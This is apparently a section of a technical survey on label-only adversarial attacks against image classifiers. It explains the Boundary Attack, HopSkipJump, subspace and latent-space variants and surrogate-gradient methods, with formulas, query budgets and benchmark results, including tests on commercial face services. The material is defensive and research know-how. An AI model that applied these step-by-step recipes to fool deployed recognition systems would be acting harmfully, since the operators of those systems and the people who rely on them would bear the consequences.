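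The paper shows five examples for each service but gives no success rate or query counts. The test therefore establishes that a label-only attack could work on a commercial system, but not how often it succeeds or how many queries it needs.

### What a rejected step could have told the attacker

When the model gives the correct label after a step, the Boundary Attack discards the step and draws another at random. It doesn't use the label to choose the next step, although the label shows which side of the boundary the failed step landed on. In the two-pixel example, the failure at (4.28, 2.59) implies that a sideways step in the opposite direction would probably succeed, but the attack is just as likely to try the wrong direction again.

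With two pixel values, the mistake wastes a query or two. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a single failed step rules out very little. Many failures from the same position would together be informative, because failed directions tend to point away from the adversarial region and successful ones into it. The attack also makes little use of its successes, since it keeps the new position but discards the direction that led there.

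Wiyatno and colleagues describe a version that draws several candidates from the same position and keeps the one closest to the original input that still fools the model. This lets the attack send queries in batches, but it still uses the rejected candidates only to adjust its step sizes.

*Triangle Attack* (2021) raises a different doubt, about whether an attack should stay at the boundary. It tests a later label-only method that normally lets its candidates lie away from the boundary. Adding a binary search to bring each candidate back to the boundary lowered the success rate, and more search steps generally lowered it further, because they used up queries. The Boundary Attack doesn't run a binary search at every step, so the result doesn't directly measure how many queries it wastes.

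Brendel and colleagues suggested improving the attack's choice of random steps by learning which steps suit a particular model, or by taking recent successes and failures into account. Brunner and colleagues changed the random draws using prior knowledge about images and a surrogate model's gradients. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the attack's inefficiency to the steps it discards, and HopSkipJump uses the labels of both failed and successful steps to estimate the gradient direction.

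## HopSkipJump step by step

Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to work out a direction from the model's labels, which the Boundary Attack uses only to adjust its step sizes. HopSkipJump tries many small random steps from the same image, then adds up the directions that kept the model wrong and subtracts the ones that brought back the correct label. The result is a rough estimate of the gradient. The attack can then take one long step along that estimate instead of many short random ones.

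Most parts of HopSkipJump are older than adversarial examples. A digital watermark is a hidden mark in an image, and someone who wants to remove it may have access only to a black-box detector that outputs yes or no. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2021) note in *SurFree* that binary search to the boundary and gradient estimation at the boundary both appear in the watermarking literature, which they trace back to 1997. They describe HopSkipJump as very similar to a watermarking attack called the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack.

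### One round

Write x for the original image and d for the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The attack needs a starting image x̃ that already gets a wrong label. In an untargeted attack, this is the original blended with enough uniform random noise to change the label. In a targeted attack, it is any image that the model assigns to the target class. Round t then has three moves:

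1. Run a binary search along the line between x and x̃. Each point on the line is a blend (1 − α)x + αx̃, so α = 0 gives the original and α = 1 gives the adversarial image. Stop when the interval that contains the boundary is no longer than a tolerance θ, and keep its adversarial end. Call this point x_t.
2. Draw B = 100√t random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1. Query the model at x_t + δu_b for each one, where δ is a small probe size. Record φ_b = +1 if the probe is adversarial and −1 if it isn't. Combine the labels and directions into an estimated gradient direction v of length 1.
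3. Move from x_t along v by a step of length ξ and query the model. If the result isn't adversarial, halve ξ and try again until it is. The new image becomes x̃ for the next round.

After the last round, one more binary search brings the image back to the boundary.

(The paper's update formula and its pseudocode weight the two images in opposite ways. The blend above follows the pseudocode, as does Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.hop_skip_jump_attack* (2019), an implementation in a security library.)

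The simplest version of the estimate in move 2 is the average

(1/B) Σ φ_b u_b,

which the attack then scales to length 1. A probe that fails in direction u counts as a vote for the opposite direction, −u.

### A round with two pixel values

The example used for the Boundary Attack had its original at (0, 0) and a model that gives a wrong label whenever the second value is above 3. Suppose HopSkipJump's binary search has also ended at (4, 3), which is 5 from the original. The true gradient direction there is (0, 1), straight up. Four probes might give these labels:

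| Direction | Label | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 0.8) | +1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | +1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | −1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.28, −0.96) | −1 | (0.28, 0.96) |

The average vote is (0.32, 0.74), or about (0.40, 0.92) after scaling. This is 23 degrees away from the true direction.

In the first round the step is as long as the current distance, so the attack moves 5 along this direction and reaches (5.98, 7.59). The image is now 9.7 from the original, almost twice as far as before. But it is well inside the adversarial region, and the straight line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (2.37, 3), only 3.82 from the original. A successful step of the Boundary Attack from the same starting point reduced the distance from 5 to 4.5.

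With the true gradient, the first round would have reduced the distance to 3.35, the second to 3.11 and the third to 3.05. The nearest adversarial point is 3 away.

An imperfect direction can also increase the distance. Suppose the attack has already reached the best point, (0, 3), and the estimate in round 4 is again (0.40, 0.92). The step and the search back to the boundary then leave the attack at a distance of 3.03. The algorithm does not reject such a move. Later steps have to be shorter and later estimates more accurate, which is why both the step length and the number of probes depend on t.

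### Correcting for lopsided labels

If x_t lay exactly on a flat boundary, about half the probes would be adversarial. The binary search stops slightly inside the adversarial region, though, so more than half usually are. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average label, φ̄, from each label:

(1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ_b − φ̄) u_b.

HopSkipJumpAttack calls φ̄ a baseline. If 70 of 100 probes are adversarial, φ̄ is 0.4, so each adversarial probe gets a weight of 0.6 and each non-adversarial probe gets −1.4. A probe with the rarer label gets a larger weight in absolute value because it gives more information about where the boundary is.

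Apart from the harmless change from B to B − 1, the plain average equals the corrected one plus φ̄ times the average of the random directions. That average direction does not depend on the model. It would be zero with infinitely many probes, but with 100 it adds noise, which the correction removes.

Chen and colleagues prove that the baseline reduces the variance of the estimate once φ̄ is typically larger than something on the order of 1/√B. For 100 probes this is about 0.1, or a split of 55 to 45. The reduction is a fraction of roughly φ̄², so it is 16% for a 70–30 split and 64% for a 90–10 split. (The formula printed in their theorem implies about four times as much. That can't be right, since an 80–20 split would then give a negative variance.)

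When every probe gets the same label, all the corrected weights are zero, so the estimate has no direction. In this case, Huawei's code averages the probe directions without subtracting the baseline, and reverses the result if every probe failed.

### Choosing the probe size and the search tolerance

Because x_t isn't exactly on the boundary, probes shorter than its distance to the boundary all get the same label. The probes therefore have to be longer than in ordinary numerical differentiation, where the best length is on the scale of the square root of the computer's rounding error. But if they are too long, they reach places where the boundary has curved away, and their labels no longer indicate its slope at x_t.

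Let R be the distance from the original to the image where the round's binary search began. For L2 distortion, Chen and colleagues set

θ = d^(−3/2) and δ = R/d.

The search then leaves x_t at most R·d^(−3/2) from the boundary. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so a probe of length δ typically moves only about δ/√d toward or away from the boundary. With δ = R/d, this distance is also R·d^(−3/2), so a typical probe moves just far enough to cross the largest gap the search can leave.

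On CIFAR-10 with R = 5, the probes are about 0.0016 long, and both the largest gap and the typical movement across the boundary are about 0.00003. If the boundary is flat, about 69% of probes are adversarial when the gap is half its maximum, and about 84% when it is at its maximum. The labels are unbalanced but still informative, and subtracting the baseline removes some of the noise.

Each halving of the interval takes only one query, so 18 queries locate the boundary to within a 170,000th of the line.

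Chen and colleagues tested five probe sizes (δ), each ten times the last, on a CIFAR-10 network and compared the gradient estimates with the true gradient at rounds 10 to 60. The middle size, which they propose, gave the best average agreement. Their formula for δ in this test gives a value ten times larger than the formula in the algorithm, so the test supports the general scale of δ better than its exact value. The baseline helped most when the probe size was badly chosen.

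One practical difficulty is that these probes need a model that accepts unrounded pixel values. A change of length 0.0016 spread over 3,072 values moves each one by less than a hundredth of a level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Saving the probes as ordinary 8-bit image files would erase the differences between nearly all of them. An attacker who can send only such files would need much larger probes, and would have to accept more error from curvature. (Huawei's code does use a larger probe in the first round, with a length of 0.1, but even that moves most values by under half a level.)

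### Choosing the step length

The first step length tried in round t is

ξ = r/√t,

where r is the distance from x to x_t. In round 1 the step equals the whole distance, in round 4 half of it and in round 25 a fifth. The factor r keeps the step in proportion as the image gets closer, and 1/√t comes from a convergence theorem. The halving is a safeguard. A long step can go right through a narrow adversarial region and out the other side, but x_t is itself adversarial, so a short enough step should be too.

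Chen and colleagues compared this rule with several others on CIFAR-10, and it gave the lowest distortion for a given number of queries. Dividing by t instead of √t, or not shrinking the fraction, was slightly slower, while fixed lengths of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 did badly.

They also tried a grid search over many step lengths, which used more queries at first but eventually converged about as fast. Huawei's version of the grid search tries 20 lengths and runs a binary search from each one that stays adversarial. This can take 380 queries per round on CIFAR-10, more than the probes need in any of the first 14 rounds.

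### The L-infinity version

To minimise the largest change to any one pixel value, the attack changes two of its moves. One is the step, which now uses only the sign of each coordinate of the estimate, so every pixel value goes up or down by the same amount ξ. Chen and colleagues chose this step because it converged faster in practice.

In the binary search, the attack clips the image instead of blending it. For a limit c, it changes only the pixel values that differ from the original by more than c, moving each one toward the original until the difference is exactly c. It searches for the smallest c at which the clipped image is still adversarial.

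If an original image has three values, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and an adversarial image has (0.6, 0.45, 0.7), the largest change is 0.4. Blending the two until the largest change is 0.1 gives (0.3, 0.4875, 0.85). Clipping each change to at most c = 0.1 gives (0.3, 0.45, 0.8). Both results have an L-infinity distortion of 0.1, but clipping keeps more of the change to the other two values, which may be what makes the image adversarial.

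The probe size is again the distance divided by d, with the distance now measured in L-infinity. The tolerance has to be finer, at θ = 1/d², because small differences in many pixels can add up to an L2 gap √d times as large as the L-infinity gap. A binary search then takes 24 queries on CIFAR-10 instead of 18.

### What a round costs

The table gives the number of queries an untargeted L2 attack on CIFAR-10 uses. The counts are for a run in which the first step length tried always works and finding the starting image takes 11 queries, as it does in Huawei's code if the first noise image fools the model.

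| Round | Binary search | Probes | Step | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100 | 1 | 130 |
| 2 | 18 | 141 | 1 | 290 |
| 3 | 18 | 173 | 1 | 482 |
| 4 | 18 | 200 | 1 | 701 |
| 5 | 18 | 223 | 1 | 943 |
| 6 | 18 | 244 | 1 | 1,206 |

Five rounds take about 960 queries, including the final binary search. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore covers five rounds, 5,000 covers about 16, and 20,000 covers about 43. The number of probes in round t grows with √t, so doubling the number of rounds takes almost three times as many queries.

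ImageNet images have 150,528 values, but this hardly changes the number of queries. The binary search takes 26 queries instead of 18, and the number of probes is the same. The larger image does make each estimate less accurate.

Probes take up 87% of the first 960 queries and about 96% of the first 20,000. The adversarial image doesn't change during probing, so a graph of distortion against queries has long flat stretches. Maho and colleagues regard these queries as the attack's main waste. They also observe that the number of probes has little effect on how fast HopSkipJump converges. With fewer probes, each step is less accurate and gains less, but the attack can take more steps with the same number of queries.

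The probes don't depend on each other, so the attacker can save time by sending a whole round of them at once. In the Boundary Attack, the attacker has to wait for each label before choosing the next step.

The binary search uses few queries, but one wrong label early on makes it discard the half of the line that contains the boundary, and every later query then searches the wrong half. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, an 18-query search has about a 60% chance of receiving at least one wrong label. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) flipped 5% of a digit classifier's labels, and the median size of HopSkipJump's changes rose from 0.006 to 0.022 on their scale. They replaced the binary search with one that estimates how noisy the labels are and repeats queries where necessary, which brought the median back to 0.006.

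### What the theorems prove

Chen and colleagues prove that the L2 version converges if the attacker has the true gradient. The result assumes a classifier with two labels and a smooth score function S, whose gradient changes gradually and is never close to zero on the boundary. The step length must be r·t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1.

By the theorem, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at x_t and the line from the original to x_t approaches 1, with a shortfall of at most c·t^(q−1) for some constant c. In the two-pixel example, the cosine is 0.60 at (4, 3), and three rounds with the true gradient raise it to 0.89, 0.96 and 0.99.

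A cosine of 1 means the line meets the boundary at a right angle. This is a stationary point, where the Boundary Attack also stops making progress. It could be the nearest adversarial example or only a local optimum.

The bound shrinks fastest when q is small, which is presumably why the algorithm uses q = 1/2. But the theorem excludes that value, because its proof requires the squares of the step fractions, t^(−2q), to have a finite sum. At q = 1/2 the squares are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. The experiment on step lengths is therefore better evidence for the choice.

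Another theorem concerns the estimate itself. If x_t is exactly on the boundary, the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. As δ shrinks to zero, this approaches 1, so the estimate has no bias in the limit. At any larger probe size it can have some, because curvature can give the wrong label to probes that run nearly parallel to the boundary.

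The bound contains the product δd, which is another reason to make δ proportional to 1/d. Substituting δ = R/d cancels d and leaves 1 − 9L²R²/(8‖∇S‖²). The bias should therefore shrink as the attack approaches the original, unless the boundary there is much more sharply curved or the gradient much weaker.

This theorem concerns the average over all possible probes and doesn't bound the error of a single batch. Even with no bias, 100 probes in 3,072 dimensions give a very rough direction. Neither result gives the number of queries needed to reach a given distortion, and no theorem in the paper covers the full algorithm with estimated gradients.

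HopSkipJump may depend less on its smoothness assumption than it appears to. Chen and colleagues tested it on a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that first turned every pixel of a handwritten digit pure black or white. This model has no gradient. With the threshold between black and white set at 0.1, about 96% of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples had an L2 distortion of 3 or less after 1,000 queries. A threshold of 0.5 makes the model harder to fool. At that setting, HopSkipJump's median distortion fell to 3 after about 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's was still 5 after 25,000.

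### Untargeted attacks in 2019 and since

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and with Opt, which searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. They used 1,000 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, and gave every attack the same starting images. The table shows the median L2 distortion against ResNet networks, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

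| Task | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| | 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 7.83 | 8.21 | 2.53 |
| | 5,000 | 5.91 | 4.76 | 0.41 |
| | 20,000 | 0.59 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
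| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump reached a distortion of 0.56 on CIFAR-10 in about five rounds. A distortion of that size typically changes pixel values by under three levels out of 255. On ImageNet, a distortion of 0.84 typically changes them by about half a level.

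In all four tasks, HopSkipJump had a lower median after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack had after 20,000. The same was true on CIFAR-100, but not on MNIST, where the two attacks were nearly level by 20,000 queries.

The gap in untargeted attacks is widest at 5,000 queries, where the Boundary Attack's median is 11 times as large as HopSkipJump's on CIFAR-10 and 14 times as large on ImageNet. By 20,000 queries, the ratios fall to about two and three. Part of the early gap may come from the Boundary Attack's step-size adjustment, which Brunner and colleagues found harmful in short runs. This adjustment less readily explains HopSkipJump's remaining advantage at 20,000 queries.

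After 1,000 queries, about 70% of HopSkipJump's untargeted adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 were within an L-infinity distance of 8/255 from the original image. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match this. But the Boundary Attack minimises L2 distortion and has no L-infinity version, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the quality of its search.

Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached an average L2 distortion of 0.33 in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, and targeted HopSkipJump needed between 5,000 and 10,000 queries to reach about the same distortion. On ImageNet, only untargeted HopSkipJump came close to the white-box attack's distortion, which was measured in targeted attacks, a harder task.

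In more recent tests, HopSkipJump is still among the best attacks but no longer clearly the best. Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, compared it with three other published label-only attacks and their own evolutionary method, DACES. They ran untargeted attacks with 30,000 queries each on 200 images per network and measured distortion over the whole run, so an attack scored well only if it made progress early.

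On CIFAR-100, HopSkipJump had the best score on three of the four networks, by a wide margin. On a ResNet-50, its score corresponds to an average L2 distortion of roughly 0.18 over the run, compared with 0.59 for the next best attack. The fourth network was a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. HopSkipJump averaged about 4.2 on it, compared with 1.7 for CGBA, a 2023 attack that searches along curved paths.

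On ImageNet, HopSkipJump came second or third on six of the seven networks, and its overall average was behind those of both versions of DACES. Duwe and colleagues tuned DACES automatically but left the other attacks at their original settings, which may explain some of DACES's lead. HopSkipJump was slow, at about 79 minutes per image, because the available code runs on CPUs and was hard to move to a GPU. DACES took 72 minutes on the same kind of CPU and 25 seconds on a GPU, so most of the difference comes from the hardware.

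### Targeted attacks and the starting image

Targeted attacks need many more queries than untargeted ones, especially on ImageNet. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median targeted change after 1,000 queries was about 47 levels per pixel value, which is plainly visible. After 20,000 queries it was about seven levels, 13 times the untargeted median. The distortion was still falling when the attacks reached their limit of 25,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the targeted median after 20,000 queries was 1.6 times the untargeted median.

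A targeted attack has a smaller region to aim for, and its starting point may also make it harder. Chen and colleagues started each attack from a randomly chosen image of the target class, and suspected that some of these images led to a poor local optimum.

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) investigated this on CIFAR-10 in *RamBoAttack*. They looked for hard cases, which are pairs of an original and a starting image for which an attack's L2 distortion was still above 0.9 after 50,000 queries. This threshold is more than four times HopSkipJump's median distortion after 20,000 queries. They found hard cases for HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT (a faster successor to Opt), and these were more common for some pairs of classes than for others. In one case, where the attack had to get a car classified as a dog, even 100,000 queries didn't bring the distortion down.

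A different starting image can change the result. Vo and colleagues attacked one picture of a car, using two different pictures of dogs as starting images. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT found a smaller change from the second dog, while the Boundary Attack did better from the first. They then tried ten starting images for each original in a set of 100 hard cases per attack. The final distortion again depended heavily on the starting image. These cases came from each attack's failures, so they don't show how much the starting image matters for a typical original.

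Vo and colleagues suggest that, besides getting stuck in local optima, the attacks follow worse directions as they approach one, because the gradient shrinks and the estimates of it become noisier. The bound on the bias fits this explanation, since it gets looser as ‖∇S‖ shrinks. More probes would reduce the noise but wouldn't get the attack out of a true local optimum.

As a precaution, the attacker can try several target-class images and start from the one whose line to the original crosses the boundary closest to the original. Ten halvings per image are enough to compare them, so trying ten images takes about 100 queries, as many as the first round of probes. The nearest crossing can still lead to a poor local optimum, and Vo and colleagues knew of no way to identify a good starting image before running the attack.

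## Why high dimension is costly, and how subspaces and substitute models help

HopSkipJump's gradient estimates are less accurate on larger images, and a short formula gives the size of the effect. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for a related attack, and Xu and colleagues use it in theirs.

### How accurate a batch of probes is

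Let g be the unit vector along the true gradient. Let u₁, …, u_q be random probe directions, also of length 1 and at right angles to each other, as random directions in this many dimensions nearly are. Let βᵢ = g·uᵢ, which measures how far probe i points along the gradient. On a flat boundary, the label gives the sign of βᵢ but not its size.

The attack adds up the probes with these signs. The sum has length √q, so the cosine of its angle to the gradient is

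γ = (|β₁| + … + |β_q|) / √q.

Squaring this gives q terms of the form βᵢ² and q(q − 1) products |βᵢ||βⱼ|, all divided by q. The squared components of g along d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each βᵢ² averages 1/d. Each product averages 2/(πd), where 2/π is the square of the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. The expected squared cosine is therefore

E[γ²] = (1 + 2(q − 1)/π) / d.

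For 100 probes on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the mean squared cosine is 64/150,528, or about 0.0004. The root-mean-square cosine is about 0.02, an angle of 88.8 degrees. On a CIFAR-10 image, 100 probes give a root-mean-square cosine of 0.14, or about 82 degrees. The attacker would need about 59,000 probes to reach a cosine of 0.5 on the larger image.

The cosine is low mainly because the attacker has only 100 probes in 150,528 dimensions. Seeing only labels lowers it little further, since an attacker who could measure every βᵢ exactly would raise the cosine only from 0.021 to 0.026.

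### Why such a poor direction still helps

A step at 88.8 degrees to the gradient is nearly perpendicular to it, but can still help because the attack's current position is usually just as badly aligned with the gradient.

Suppose the boundary is flat, its nearest point is 0.5 from the original, and the attack's current image is on the boundary, 50 from the original. The line from the original to the current image then has a cosine of 0.5/50 = 0.01 with the gradient, compared with 0.02 for the gradient estimate. The line and the estimate are nearly at right angles, so the squared cosine of their best combination is the sum of their squared cosines, 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.0005. In that direction, the boundary is about 22 from the original.

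Later estimates still add to the total because their small correct parts all point the same way, while their errors point in unrelated directions. Ten rounds of 100 probes would reduce the distance to 7.6, and 100 rounds would reduce it to 2.4. After that, halving the distance takes about four times as many probes.

This calculation also supports HopSkipJump's step rule, which the convergence theorem doesn't quite cover. Once the current line is as accurate as t estimates combined, the best step along a new estimate is 1/√t of the current distance. However, the calculation simplifies the boundary by treating it as flat, and HopSkipJump's untargeted distortion on ImageNet fell faster between 5,000 and 20,000 queries than it predicts.

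### Probing in fewer dimensions

An attacker can get a better estimate from the same number of probes by drawing them from a subspace with n dimensions instead of d. If the subspace contains a share ρ² of the gradient's squared length, the expected squared cosine becomes

ρ² (1 + 2(q − 1)/π) / n.

An attacker can build such a subspace by drawing random patterns of 56 by 56 pixels in three colours and enlarging them to 224 by 224. This leaves 9,408 dimensions, one sixteenth of the original number. If the gradient lay entirely inside the subspace, an estimate from 100 probes would have a cosine of about 0.08 with the gradient. Restricting the probes improves the estimate whenever the subspace contains more than one sixteenth of the gradient's squared length. A randomly chosen subspace contains only one sixteenth on average, which gives no improvement, so the attacker needs some idea of where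 gradients tend to lie.

For images, they tend to lie among smooth, low-frequency patterns, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar gradients. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, found that a subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions could hold half of the gradient's length (ρ = 0.5), and so a quarter of its squared length. That quadruples the squared cosine, which is worth as much as four times the probes, and raises the cosine from 0.02 to 0.04. (They give about 0.06, but their own formula allows at most 0.052.)

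However, a search confined to the subspace can't get closer than twice the minimum distance when ρ = 0.5 and the boundary is flat. An unrestricted search would need about 59,000 probes to get that close, so this limit should matter little at the usual query budgets.

QEBA is HopSkipJump with probes from one of three subspaces:

- In the spatial version, the attack draws a small random pattern and enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring values.
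- In the frequency version, it draws random weights for the lowest frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, the decomposition that JPEG compression uses, and converts them back to pixels.
- In the third version, the attacker computes gradients on other models for many images and keeps the 9,408 directions that account for most of their variation (their principal components).

Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet images. The table shows the share of attacks that brought the typical change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, below a limit.

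| Limit | Queries | HopSkipJump | Spatial | Frequency | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 8 levels | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 8 levels | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 2.5 levels | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 2.5 levels | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

At the stricter limit, the spatial version did slightly better with 10,000 queries than HopSkipJump did with 20,000. This is a large reduction in queries, though smaller than the factor of four that ρ = 0.5 suggests. A single attack changes the result by two percentage points, so most of the differences between the subspaces mean little. The principal components took by far the most preparation and did no better. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 gradients were too few to find good components in 150,528 dimensions.

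They also tested the attack on two commercial face services, which accept only 8-bit images. The attack therefore rounds each probe before sending it and uses the rounded change in its estimate. On one pair of images per service, the subspace versions produced smaller and smoother changes than HopSkipJump did.

Smooth patterns also worked better in other experiments. For a 2018 contest, Brunner and colleagues tested a random-guessing attack. It adds random noise of a set length to a 64-by-64-pixel image, and reduces that length whenever a guess fools the model. After 1,000 queries, the median distortion was 11.15 with independent noise on each pixel and 4.28 with Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics. This attack doesn't estimate a gradient, so the smooth directions themselves must be more likely to fool the models.

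Xu and colleagues tested the 9,408-dimensional subspace on their attack, ARS-OPT, which searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. Against a Swin vision transformer, restricting the probes to this subspace reduced the mean untargeted distortion after 10,000 queries from 7.21 to 3.99. This factor of 1.8 is close to the factor of two that the flat-boundary calculation gives for ρ = 0.5.

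Garcia, Chen and colleagues report in *Less is More* that reducing the dimension can double HopSkipJump's success rate and produce images up to ten times closer to natural ones by their measures. They argue that a search in fewer dimensions gains more information about the structure of natural images, so it finds more of the model's ordinary generalisation errors. The measurements are more convincing than this explanation, which relies on a simplified model of the data and an inequality that gives only an upper limit on the information.

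### Searching a generator's latent space

An attacker can also use a neural network to learn the reduced space. An autoencoder has an encoder E, which compresses an image into a short list of k numbers called a latent vector, and a decoder G, which turns a latent vector back into an image. Changing the latent vector tends to change shapes and textures rather than add pixel noise. An earlier attack, Latent-HSJA, ran HopSkipJump in the latent space of an image generator.

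*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons why such searches stall. First, the decoder's possible outputs form a surface with at most k dimensions, which may not pass through any adversarial region near the original. Second, the decoder doesn't reproduce the original exactly. If its best reconstruction is at an L2 distance of 5 from the original, every image the search can produce has a distortion of at least 5, however many queries the attacker makes.

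Their attack adds only the difference between two decoded images to the original x:

x + G(z) − G(E(x)).

When z equals E(x), the decoded images cancel and the result is exactly x. The attack can therefore make very small changes while keeping the original's fine texture.

Khine and colleagues also say that this expands the search space to as many as 2k dimensions. Their theorem shows only that the set of all differences between decoded images has at most 2k dimensions, so it doesn't establish any increase. In an attack on one image, E(x) is fixed and only z varies. The possible modified images then form the decoder's original surface, shifted to pass through x, which adds no dimensions. The benefit more likely comes from removing the reconstruction error.

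That benefit seems large. Khine and colleagues report that, in targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, the changes were six times smaller than with the best earlier methods. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet also worked for attacks on photographs of places and faces, whereas Latent-HSJA needs a generator made for the kind of image under attack.

### Borrowing a gradient from another model

A surrogate model's gradient can be a much better search direction than a random probe, and computing it uses no queries to the target. On a 224-by-224 image, a surrogate gradient that has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's gradient is as accurate as an estimate from about 2,400 random probes.

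Brunner and colleagues used such gradients to bias the Boundary Attack's sideways steps. At each step, their attack computes the surrogate's gradient and removes the part that points along the line to the original. It then mixes the result with the random step, usually giving the surrogate at most half the weight. They combined this with Perlin noise and with a mask that makes larger changes where the current image differs more from the original. These are their success rates for targeted attacks on Inception-v3:

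| Added to the Boundary Attack | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 33% |
| Surrogate | 19% | 38% |
| Mask | 22% | 44% |
| Perlin noise | 31% | 57% |
| Perlin noise and mask | 46% | 80% |
| All three | 48% | 85% |

The surrogate helped least, but it was weak. A direct transfer attack using it succeeded on only 9% of the images. In the 2018 contest, Brunner and colleagues used two surrogates, one of which had been trained to resist attacks. Adding them to Perlin noise lowered the median distortion after 1,000 queries from 15.1 to 9.5.

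SQBA (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024, *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*) relies first on the surrogate and later on random probes. It computes surrogate gradients at several points between the original image and one that fools the surrogate, then follows the gradient that brings the current image closest to the original while keeping it adversarial. When the steps become short, it switches to estimating the gradient from random probes, as HopSkipJump does, but with a tenth as many or slightly more. Park and colleagues report about five times the success rate of other label-only attacks at budgets of 100 and 250 queries. Those budgets suit SQBA, since HopSkipJump can't finish its first round in 100 queries.

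Prior-OPT, by Ma and colleagues, measures how much weight the surrogate deserves. Like ARS-OPT, it looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. The attack first combines its random probes into one direction, using only their signs. It then uses binary searches to measure how quickly the distance to the boundary changes along this direction and along the surrogate's gradient, and weights the two accordingly. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of α with the true one, the expected squared cosine of the estimate is

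α² + (1 − α²)(1 + 2(q − 2)/π) / (d − 1),

where q counts the surrogate's gradient as one of the probes.

A simpler version, Prior-Sign-OPT, gives the surrogate's direction the same weight as any other probe. This saves queries but makes poor use of a good surrogate. Even a perfect surrogate would supply just one of q equally weighted directions, so with 100 probes the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be only 0.1.

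### When the surrogate is a poor guide

In theory, even a weak surrogate improves Prior-OPT's estimate, since α only has to exceed roughly 0.002 on a 224-by-224 image. But the formula counts only probes and omits the queries used by the binary searches. The table shows mean L2 distortions after 10,000 queries in untargeted ImageNet attacks. Sign-OPT is the version without a surrogate.

| Target | No surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 and a second surrogate |
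|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 4.75 | 2.16 | 1.98 |
| Swin Transformer | 9.90 | 9.63 | 4.90 |
| ViT | 4.57 | 5.20 | 3.61 |

ResNet-50 worked well as a substitute for ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same design. It barely helped against the Swin Transformer and made the attack on ViT, another transformer, worse. Adding ConViT, which is closer in design to both transformers, helped a lot.

Against ViT, the attack with ResNet-50 as its surrogate was ahead at 2,000 queries (22.7 against 25.3) but had fallen behind by 5,000. This is probably because a surrogate makes similar errors in every round, whereas errors from fresh random probes tend to cancel out. Once the attack has used what the two models have in common, another gradient from the same surrogate adds little, and the attack still uses queries to decide how much weight to give it.

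Targeted attacks have a further problem, because a direction that reaches the target class in the model under attack may never reach it in the surrogate. Ma and colleagues' attack then uses whichever wrong class the surrogate reaches in that direction, so the surrogate's gradient may be for a different boundary. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4 with one surrogate, Prior-OPT was well ahead of Sign-OPT at 2,000 queries (49.8 against 65.2, where lower is better) but behind at 20,000 (19.8 against 16.3).

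Brunner and colleagues point out that a biased Boundary Attack with a poor surrogate is slower but can still succeed, because its random steps cover every direction. A pure transfer attack with the same surrogate may never succeed.

Combining subspaces with surrogates doesn't always improve an attack. In Xu and colleagues' untargeted attacks on the Swin Transformer, the subspace alone gave a mean distortion of 3.99 after 10,000 queries, and adding ResNet-50 as a surrogate raised it to 4.31. Using ResNet-50 and ConViT without the subspace gave the best result, 3.23. In targeted attacks, the subspace alone was best, with a mean distortion of 3.79 after 20,000 queries, compared with 6.90 for the two surrogates without it.

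## Searching for the shortest ray, and boundary moves without gradient estimates

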